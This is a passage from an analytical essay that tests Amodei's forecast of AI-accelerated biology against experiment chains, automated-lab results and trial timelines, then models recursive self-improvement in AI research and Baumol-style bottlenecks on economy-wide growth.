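2. With many more talented researchers, the rate could rise at least tenfold.
3. Most other progress in biology and medicine follows from these discoveries.
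4. Five to ten years would therefore bring 50 to 100 years of progress.

The result depends heavily on step 3. If major discoveries drive half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, progress speeds up by a factor of 5.5 (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1). Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, and five years would bring roughly 27. If the two halves are complements with equal weights and a σ of 1/2, the CES function gives a factor of only 1.8.

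The history of drug development is evidence against step 3. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, McCarty reports that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. OpenAI points out that biomedical research has become steadily less productive despite such tools. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. Researchers call this trend Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips.

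The trend weakens step 3 but doesn't refute it. A count of drugs doesn't measure how much each one helps, and a new drug has to beat a growing stock of effective older ones. Regulators also ask for more evidence than they did in 1950.

Amodei doubts that biology could make a century of progress in one year, because too many things would have to work the first time, including animal experiments and the designs of microscopes and expensive laboratories.

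### Does biology lack talent?

Step 2 assumes that biology is short of talent. Amodei supports this by noting that a tiny number of researchers make the major discoveries, and that the same people often make several. Luck alone would rarely produce repeats. If 1,000 equally good laboratories made ten discoveries at random, the chance that any laboratory made two would be about 4%.

But repeat discoverers may also have better resources, because early success brings grants, equipment and good students. Sociologists call this accumulated advantage. In 2018 Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt compared young Dutch scientists who had narrowly won or missed a grant. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as the others, although reviewers had given both groups nearly identical scores. More funding doesn't necessarily mean more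 discoveries, and the mathematics olympiad results suggest that ability counts too. The difference between ability and resources is important for AI because copying a talented AI doesn't provide another laboratory for the copy to use.

Amodei also argues that many discoveries could have come years earlier. He writes that CRISPR had been known since the 1980s as part of the bacterial immune system, but that people took another 25 years to realize they could use it for gene editing. The delay was less avoidable than this suggests, because in 1987 biologists had found only a strange repeated pattern in bacterial DNA. In 2005 they reported that the segments between the repeats matched viruses. Finding the match required databases with enough bacterial and viral genomes, which didn't exist in 1987. Biologists showed in 2007 that bacteria use the segments for defense, and gene editing followed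 about five years later.

But some of the delay was avoidable. The Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica noticed the match in 2003, but several journals rejected his paper. Katalin Karikó, whose work led to the mRNA vaccines, lost her path to a professorship in 1995 after failing to win grants. In 2019 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders published about 8% more papers in a field after one of its star scientists died. These cases support Amodei's view that scientific communities neglect promising ideas, but more intelligence would help only if someone also funded and published those ideas.

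AI could speed up discovery even without better foresight. Suppose biologists in 1990 knew of 200 puzzling features of bacteria, one of which would lead to gene editing, and a team needed a year to investigate each. Ten teams would take about ten years on average to find the right one, while 200 teams would take one year. Using 200 teams would require 20 times as many laboratories and minds.

Amodei's remaining argument is that successful projects were often cheap or began as afterthoughts, which suggests that ingenuity mattered more than money. But cheap projects may account for many successes simply because there are so many of them. Suppose 10,000 small projects each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a major discovery, and 100 large ones each have a 1-in-50 chance. On average, the small projects would produce ten discoveries and the large ones two, even though each large project is 20 times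 as likely to succeed. A fair test would compare success rates, which requires counting the failures too.

Some cheap discoveries also depend on expensive earlier work. AlphaFold, which Amodei calls perhaps the most powerful example of AI transforming biology, learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over about fifty years. Overall, his three arguments make a shortage of talent plausible, but they don't establish how much of a tenfold increase talent alone could achieve.

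### Ten rounds in ten years

Even with unlimited talent, an experiment that depends on the results of another can't start until those results are in. The table shows how many successive rounds of experiments fit into a given period if thinking takes no time.

| Length of one round | Rounds in 1 year | Rounds in 5 years | Rounds in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 months | 4 | 20 | 40 |
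| 1 month | 12 | 60 | 120 |

If each round takes a year, a century of progress fits into ten years only if its longest chain of dependent rounds has ten or fewer. Fitting a century of progress into one year would leave room for a single round, however many laboratories took part.

The main steps in the history of CRISPR come close to this limit:

1. 1987: biologists find the repeated pattern.
2. 2005: they report that the segments between the repeats match viruses.
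3. 2007: experiments show that bacteria use the system for defense.
4. 2010: researchers show that the system cuts viral DNA at precise places.
5. 2011: they find a second piece of RNA that the system needs.
6. 2012: they reprogram it to cut DNA at a place of their choice.
7. 2013: they edit human cells.
8. 2019 to 2023: American doctors test a treatment on patients with sickle cell disease, and regulators approve it.

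These eight steps took 36 years. Most of the laboratory work used bacteria or cells, so each experiment could take only weeks or months. Faster researchers might have gone from the viral match to edited human cells in two or three years instead of eight, but they would still have needed years to follow the patients.

The mRNA vaccines fit Amodei's picture better, because much of the work could happen in parallel. In 1990 researchers injected mice with mRNA, which carries a gene's instructions, and found that their muscles made the protein it encoded. Karikó and Drew Weissman reported in 2005 how to stop mRNA from provoking inflammation. Other groups developed fatty particles to carry mRNA into cells and learned how to hold a coronavirus protein in the right shape. Developers combined these advances in 2020, and the longest chain of discoveries that had to happen in order was shorter than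 the full list.

Both histories probably understate the number of rounds, because they leave out failed attempts and a single published result may have taken many experiments. If each of the eight CRISPR steps took five rounds, the chain would have 40 rounds, which would have to average three months each to fit into ten years.

### How fast automated laboratories are

Robots can shorten a round of experiments by working continuously and sending results straight to an AI. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed chemical mixtures for making a protein without living cells, the robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and 29,527 mixtures, the protein cost $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of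 $698.

The six rounds took six months, although each reaction needed only about 20 hours. If all the reactions in each round had run at once, biological waiting would have taken five days across the six rounds, or about 3% of the total time. Much of the rest probably went to running hundreds of plates and fixing problems. Staff changed the chemical stocks after copies of the same mixture gave very different results. They also ordered new ingredients and improved the DNA and cell extract between rounds. Automation could still shorten such rounds a great deal, because so little of the delay was biological.

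It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Before the fourth round, the team gave it internet access and the paper describing the previous record, but GPT-5 had already suggested several ingredients critical to that record. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) adds that the team tested only one protein in one system and that people still had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedure.

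Other laboratories have automated more of the scientific reasoning. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that identifies questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that automated laboratories have been shown to work only with limited sets of equipment. It also notes that in January 2026 the team behind A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, corrected its claims about the novelty of the materials it had made.

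Robots also miss problems that a person might notice. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining a project. A robot would have needed to pick up the dish and detect an oily film. The title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that people also still fix the robots.

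*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) estimates AI's effect on a typical three-year project. It assumes 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work, three of which are biological waiting that nobody can shorten.

| AI and robots | Length of project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 months | 1 |
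| Thinking and laboratory work 2 times as fast | 19.5 months | 1.8 |
| Thinking 100 times as fast, laboratory work unchanged | 12.2 months | 3 |
| Thinking 100 times and laboratory work 25 times as fast | 3.6 months | 10 |

Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out new methods, such as simulations that replace experiments, so their tenfold figure is a short-run estimate in Amodei's sense. It could rise if researchers find ways to avoid waiting for biological processes.

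But the figure may be too high even for present methods. If nine of the 12 laboratory months were biological waiting, the speed-up in the fastest case would be less than fourfold. Some of the evidence for faster laboratory work also comes from systems that run many experiments at once. One automated system ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as a person, partly by handling 16 samples in parallel. Experiments that depend on earlier results can't run in parallel, so a chain of them wouldn't be 40 times as fast.

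### Replacing animal tests

Drug regulators are beginning to accept some of the methods Amodei hoped for. In September 2026, the FDA changed its rules to clarify that companies can use non-animal safety tests where appropriate before trying a drug on people (FDA, 2026). Congress had put similar wording into law nearly four years earlier, according to the campaign group Rise for Animals (*FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In*, 2026).

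A company still has to convince the FDA that a particular test works. One candidate is an organ chip, a small device containing living human cells. In a study of 27 drugs, a liver chip detected 87% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms, according to Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). The FDA had not yet qualified the chip for general use. Caution is reasonable, because 27 drugs are too few to measure how often rare errors occur. Even if all 27 had been harmless, a chip that wrongly flags 10% of harmless drugs would have had a 6% chance of flagging none of them.

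The possible savings are large. Nexithon Technologies reports that a typical antibody drug requires tests on 144 primates costing up to $50,000 each, or about $7 million in total. But there are obstacles beyond the science. *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports difficulties in expanding the new methods and getting different countries to accept them. Drug companies and laboratory groups also want flexibility over when they can drop animal tests for cancer drugs, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders call for flexibility in guidance aimed at reducing animal testing*.

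Replacing animals would shorten only part of a drug's development. If it saved one of the 15.6 years estimated earlier, the total would fall by about 6%. Amodei hopes for a larger gain from cell and animal models that predict human results more accurately, since fewer drugs would then fail in trials.

### Shortening human trials

Trials can also end sooner if doctors measure an early sign of benefit. In 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 12 to 0 to accept a test for leftover cancer cells in trials for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Doctors can use the test after about a year, whereas the cancer may take many years to return.

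Researchers first had to check this test against older trials that had followed patients for years. An early marker of aging would need similar checking, but few trials have followed healthy people long enough to provide it. Early signs can mislead without such checks. Between 2013 and 2017, the FDA approved cancer drugs for 46 uses on early evidence. Ian Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that only 20 of those uses had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life after more than five years.

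In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby who had a genetic disease with a gene-editing drug that researchers had designed for his mutation in about six months. That November, the FDA's leaders proposed a way to approve such drugs after tests on only a few patients. This makes sense when doctors know exactly which mutation causes a disease, but it wouldn't work for Alzheimer's, whose causes are still unclear.

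The delay between discovery and treatment determines how much of Amodei's century would reach patients. Suppose AI makes medical discoveries ten times as fast from its first day. Until the first of them finishes its trials, patients receive treatments from the old pipeline at the usual rate. Over ten years they receive

delay + 10 × (10 − delay)

years' worth of new treatments, as long as the delay is no more than ten years.

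| Years from discovery to patients | Years' worth of treatments in ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91 |
| 3 | 73 |
| 5 | 55 |
| 7 | 37 |
| 10 | 10 |

With the one-year delay Amodei assumes, patients would receive nearly a century of treatments. They would receive less than 50 years' worth if the delay were longer than about five and a half years. Hospitals would also have to test ten times as many drugs. They could do this with the same total number of trial patients only if the average drug's effect were about 3.2 times as large, because the number of patients each trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

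### Too hopeful or too cautious

Many biologists think estimates like Amodei's are too optimistic. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior researchers about the speed-ups in the paper's fastest scenario. Seven of the eight thought the figures for running experiments and generating hypotheses were too high, and all seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought that figure was too high. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. The survey was small, and the researchers were judging AI far beyond anything they had used, but they had detailed knowledge of their own projects, which had taken an average of six years.

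McCarty agrees with Amodei about the main obstacles but thinks biologists need better experiments and measurements before AI can reach its full potential. Biologists often have to put a plant gene into a bacterium to find out whether it will work there. Hundreds of the roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes in *E. coli*, the most widely studied microbe, have unknown functions. DNA is also expensive to make. At about ten cents a letter, the price McCarty gives, the DNA for 10,000 new proteins, each 1,000 building blocks long, would cost about $3 million.

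McCarty also gives reasons to expect these limits to weaken. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, but another bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, doubles in less than ten, so switching organisms could halve some waits. Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, would help find such replacements and invent new measurement tools. The disagreement is therefore mainly about timing. If better tools take five years to arrive, a ten-year forecast includes only five years of their benefits.

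Amodei expected a minority of readers to find his forecast "pretty tame". He replied that society could probably absorb little more change without extreme turbulence. This is a reason to prefer a slower pace, but it doesn't show that biology requires one. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor makes a similar complaint about Charles Jones's fastest scenario, in which the economy grows by 13% a year in 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, arguing that AI will automate work sooner than Jones assumes.

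The best argument that Amodei is too cautious about biology is that AI might need fewer rounds of experiments. He bases his tenfold figure on what a much larger number of talented researchers could do, but a mind well above the human level might also predict results that people have to test. If it could skip nine rounds in ten, a chain of 100 monthly rounds would take ten months instead of more than eight years. This is more plausible for a new microscope, whose designers understand the physics of light well, than for a drug that acts on thousands of poorly understood proteins.

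## Applying the estimate to AI research itself

AI research doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or for patients to complete trials, and it produces better AI, which can then do more AI research. If other limits are weak, progress could drive further progress, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*.

### Amodei and Yudkowsky on the loop

In the footnote where Amodei predicted a smaller effect than people imagine, he also wrote that AI will keep getting smarter quickly, and that other factors will limit what it achieves. This argument is mainly about using intelligence, not producing it. A cancer laboratory might gain little from an AI twice as capable, but we can't infer from this how soon an AI company could build one.

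Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how large the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are, meaning how much extra intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve minds. His case for high returns relies partly on human evolution. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains and achieve vastly more, and they evolved in a few million years without any obvious sign that each step was much harder than the last. He argues that if a blind process could find such gains, engineers should be able to find them too.

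The gap between what apes and humans have achieved is reasonable evidence that returns to intelligence were high between the two, but weaker evidence about returns beyond the human level. People also had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they developed science, so accumulated knowledge explains part of the gap. Yudkowsky proposed that each side of the debate write down a formal curve of returns and say which past observations would refute it. Economists have since begun to do so.

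### When progress feeds itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026.

Better algorithms affect the pace of further improvement in two ways. They change how hard the next idea is to find, which is the φ of Jones's model. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. Progress accelerates by itself, with no extra people or chips, if

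φ + (research gain from 1% more capability × capability gain from 1% better algorithms) > 1,

where both gains are percentages. The table shows how the sum on the left, the total elasticity, affects the number of months each doubling of efficiency takes.

| Total elasticity | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

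If the total stayed at 1.5 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. No real system could double infinitely many times, so the total would have to fall at some point. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts".

If the total were 0.5, progress would slow down even if AI did all the research, because ideas would get harder to find faster than the researchers improved. A machine able to design better machines would therefore not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, contrary to a common assumption. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that such a machine would "unquestionably" cause one.

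### Waiting for experiments

AI researchers can think of new algorithms quickly, but testing them requires training models, which takes chips. If researchers and computing power are complements, a million AI researchers would soon be waiting for experiments. If the two are good substitutes, the researchers could make up for scarce chips by choosing experiments more carefully.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ between computing power and labor from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They looked at how much computing power per employee rose as wages rose relative to the price of computing. Their estimate depended on what they assumed researchers need.

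| What researchers need | Estimated σ | Research effort with 100 times as many researchers and the same chips |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | about 35 times as much |
| Experiments nearly as large as the best models | about 0 | no more than before |

The last column assumes equal weights in the CES function.

An invented example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and companies respond by using 300 times as much of it per researcher. Computing and researchers then look like substitutes, because use rose far more than the price fell. But suppose the largest models also grow so that each full-size experiment needs 300 times as much computing, and therefore costs 30 times as much. Companies are then running the same number of these experiments per researcher as before, despite the higher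 price, so experiments and researchers look like strict complements.

Whitfill and Wu consider an explosion from software alone possible if σ is above 1, though the evidence on how fast ideas get harder to find is mixed. If σ is below 1, such an explosion would require φ above 1. If φ were above 1, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

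The data aren't good enough to show which value is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, which amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. They warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the result if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

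The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. Calculating the price of computing in a different way lowers σ to 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check.

Using small experiments to predict the results of large ones may be more promising. If researchers can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. An AI that became better at this would make the shortage of chips less of a limit on research.

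However, some algorithms work well only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. A small test would make it look almost worthless. Based on his guess about how AI companies measure progress, Davidson thinks such algorithms only slightly weaken the case for an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found so many large-scale methods because their supply of chips kept growing. With a fixed supply, they might look for methods that suit small runs.

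### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ by asking how much research improves when AI improves. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their threshold follows in three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. So 1% more efficiency has required about 1% more research effort to keep the pace steady.
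2. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, so each point requires roughly 15% more efficiency.
3. Each point must therefore increase research effort by at least 15%, or progress will slow down unless people or chips are added.

They then estimate the actual increase. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or an increase of about 9%. On this estimate the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

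The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and making researchers four times as productive doesn't quadruple research if they have the same chips. If labor and computing count equally and σ is 1, research effort doubles, which is a gain of 4.4% per point.

But the gain per point could have increased recently without changing the average. Suppose productivity rose to 1.5 times its starting level over the first ten points and to 4 times that level over the last six. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but each of the last six points would have added about 18%, which is above the threshold.

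The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%. Faster growth in inputs would raise it again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but it can't rule out a self-sustaining loop today.

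### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop requires AI to be good only at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate this narrow capability from the broad capabilities that the rest of the economy needs. A company's models might improve rapidly at coding, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, while barely improving at running a hospital. The company would then see an explosion in its own research, with little effect on the hospital.

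Even within AI research, improving one part may have a limited effect on the whole. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing. If AI makes one of them infinitely efficient, training becomes only twice as efficient, and further progress depends on the process AI hasn't improved.

Early results on easily checked work fit this pattern. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their gains roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on people kept producing gains for longer. The agents seem to have made the easy improvements and then struggled to find harder ones.

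Cunningham and colleagues report that company tests of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave similarly mixed results. AI models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but they solved few complex debugging problems. These problems differ from the real work of training a model, so the results are weak evidence about how much AI helps researchers.

Models seem to be improving at judgment. In an Anthropic comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models in 2025.

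### Has AI doubled the pace at Anthropic?

The most direct evidence about a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models.

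METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

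1. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If the growth of training compute hasn't changed, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If they count equally and σ is 1, labor must become four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary gain is perhaps tenfold.

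Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold, close to Cotra's figure. But step 2 assumes that the computing available for experiments grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with more productive researchers would buy more computing for them. In his model, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. Doubling progress therefore requires labor to become 3.5 times as productive if computing for experiments stays fixed, but only twice as productive if that computing also doubles. Allowing for the growth in computing, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

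METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but that doesn't answer Tadepalli's objection, which is about compute for experiments. The objection also matters for the forecast, because an acceleration that needs ever more chips can continue only as fast as the company can buy them.

New methods can also speed up progress without feedback from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies developed reasoning models and relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A doubling of the pace alone therefore doesn't show that AI caused it.

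### Why more code may not mean more progress

Each Anthropic engineer added roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to a company report that Cunningham and colleagues cite. METR estimates a much smaller speed-up in capabilities, of about twofold.

The gap can arise because coding is only part of research. Suppose a researcher spends two days of a ten-day experiment writing code and the other eight choosing what to test, waiting for results and interpreting them. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the experiment takes 8.25 days and the researcher works only 1.21 times as fast. The amount of code can also grow for reasons unrelated to progress. When code takes almost no effort to produce, people ask for extra tools, throwaway tests and longer programs that they wouldn't have written themselves.

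The share of research that AI leads is a better measure, but it has a similar weakness. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and counts work done rather than results.

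Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the same is true of Anthropic's research budget, the 26% of the human work is about 9% of that budget. In Jones's model, even if Claude did this work infinitely well and the savings were spent on everything else, research would speed up by a factor of only about 1.2 at σ = 1/2. If METR's twofold estimate is correct, much of the gain must have another explanation, such as Claude's help with work that people still lead, more computing power, or a higher σ.

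### The measurement that would settle it

The missing number is how much more research a team completes when it gets a better model and nothing else changes. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on it, and they suggest a randomized trial. A company could run one as follows:

1. Assign research teams at random to the newest model or the previous one, and give every team the same computing budget.
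2. After a few months, measure how much each team has reduced the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Repeat the measurement at several model sizes, in case an improvement works only at large scale.
3. Divide the percentage difference in the teams' progress by the number of ECI points between the two models.
4. Compare the result with the threshold, recalculated from the company's own records of algorithmic progress and research spending.

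If the company also varied the computing budgets at random, the trial would show whether researchers and chips are substitutes. The company could reduce the cost by using teams of AI agents in place of some human teams. The main difficulty is that teams share ideas, so those with the older model might benefit from discoveries made with the newer one.

Step 4 matters because outsiders may have the threshold wrong. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of their training compute were typically too high. Outsiders usually attribute to algorithms whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. If their overestimates of compute have grown over time,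 algorithms have improved faster than they think and the true threshold is below 15%. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with small final training runs if experiments use most of the chips.

The performance measure chosen in step 2 could also bias the trial. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Companies can compare this loss across many models, but it would show no gain for a team that discovered a much better form of reinforcement learning.

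## Going from one field to the whole economy

If an AI company improves its models twice as fast, nursing, construction and farming don't necessarily improve twice as fast. Much of the work in the economy has been hard to improve, and growth models differ on how much this work holds back the rest of the economy and how long people will have to do it.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen observed that a string quartet took as many musicians and minutes to perform as it always had, even though factory workers had become many times more productive. Orchestras still had to raise pay to keep musicians from leaving for other jobs, so concerts became more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*.

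Suppose 100 workers can each make one shirt or give one haircut an hour, and people want equal numbers of each. The table shows what happens as shirt-making improves but haircutting doesn't.

| Shirts per worker per hour | Shirt-makers | Barbers | Output of each per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 9 | 91 | 91 |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Going from 1 shirt to 10 raises total output by 82%, while going from 10 to 100 raises it by only 9%. After that, nearly everyone works as a barber, and the economy can grow only as fast as barbers become more productive. Charles Jones concludes that growth depends more on what is "essential and yet hard to improve" than on what we do well.

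*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats AI as the latest form of automation. If a fixed share of essential tasks, such as cutting hair, always needs people, those tasks eventually limit growth. If machines do every task in producing both goods and ideas, growth can become explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

### Bottlenecks that act twice

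Benjamin Jones warns that "double bottlenecks" make AI's effect on the whole economy smaller than its effect on a research field. Slow tasks limit progress within each field, and industries that improve slowly then limit progress across the economy.

Suppose productivity grows by 2% a year in every industry, and AI takes over half of the human research tasks in industries that receive half of all spending. At σ = 1/2, research there can speed up at most ninefold, so productivity grows by at most 18% a year. The whole economy then grows by at most 10%, the average of 18% and 2%. But as the fast industries' products become cheaper, people spend a shrinking share of their income on them. If σ between industries is also 1/2 and workers can move, growth falls to about 7% after ten years and 5% after twenty. This assumes the fast industries keep improving by 18% a year, which is optimistic because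 ideas get harder to find.

Jones's model of research also takes wages and the price of machines as given. He considers this reasonable because research and development is only about 3% of the economy. If AI overcame the bottlenecks and changed many industries at once, wages and prices would change too, and forecasters would need a model of the whole economy.

### Unlimited software and unlimited thinking

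Jones and Tonetti built such a model for the United States. As in Benjamin Jones's model of research, people or machines do each task, whichever is cheaper, and the tasks are complements. In the March 2026 draft, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3.

The table shows how much output would rise if AI became infinitely productive at some of the work and everything else stayed the same. It uses the earlier formula for inputs that can't move.

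| Work AI does without limit | Share of the economy | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% |
| Cognitive work | one-third | 11% | 19% | 50% |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times |

The March draft lists a gain of 18% for cognitive work at σ = 0.3, but the formula gives 19%. Charles Jones may have since lowered σ to 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor quoted in July. Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's latest article, reports a gain of 19% if AI replaces cognitive labor worth half of all inputs, which also matches σ = 0.2.

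A 19% gain spread over ten years would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to US growth, nearly doubling its usual rate of 2%.

In the table, displaced workers also stay idle, which is unrealistic if AI takes over half of all paid work. If they moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the gain from automating cognitive work at σ = 0.3 would rise from 19% to about 48%. In the 95% case, about 13 times as many people could do the remaining tasks, and output would be about 48 times as high instead of 3.6 times. Retraining most of the workforce would take years, so the gain would probably fall between the two figures in each case for a long time.

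Losing an input lowers output much more than an unlimited supply of it would raise output. At σ = 0.3, unlimited software adds less than 1% to output, but losing nine-tenths of existing software would cut output by about half if nothing could take its place. For this reason, Charles Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that harm from AI could come quickly even if the economic benefits arrive slowly.

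### Why past automation didn't speed up growth

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

Automation lets people concentrate on fewer tasks. If machines are plentiful enough that their owners' share of income stays stable, each year of automation multiplies income per person by

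(1 − x)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over that year. This has the same form as the earlier formula for a laboratory that can move its spending. The table shows the resulting growth per year.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth at σ = 0.3 | Growth at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 4% | 6% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 16% | 23% |
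| 26% (95% in ten years) | 53% | 82% |

If automation proceeds at its historical rate of 1.7% and σ = 0.3, it alone produces growth of about 2.5%, somewhat more than actual growth. Automation could therefore have driven most of America's growth without speeding it up, because the pace of automation was steady.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that at least 87% of the growth in productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. As in a research laboratory, further improvements in machines doing a fixed set of tasks would have added less and less.

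### A slow explosion

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add feedback from research. Ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They simulate one future in which past patterns continue and another in which all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry.

| | Past patterns continue | All machines improve like computers |
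|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
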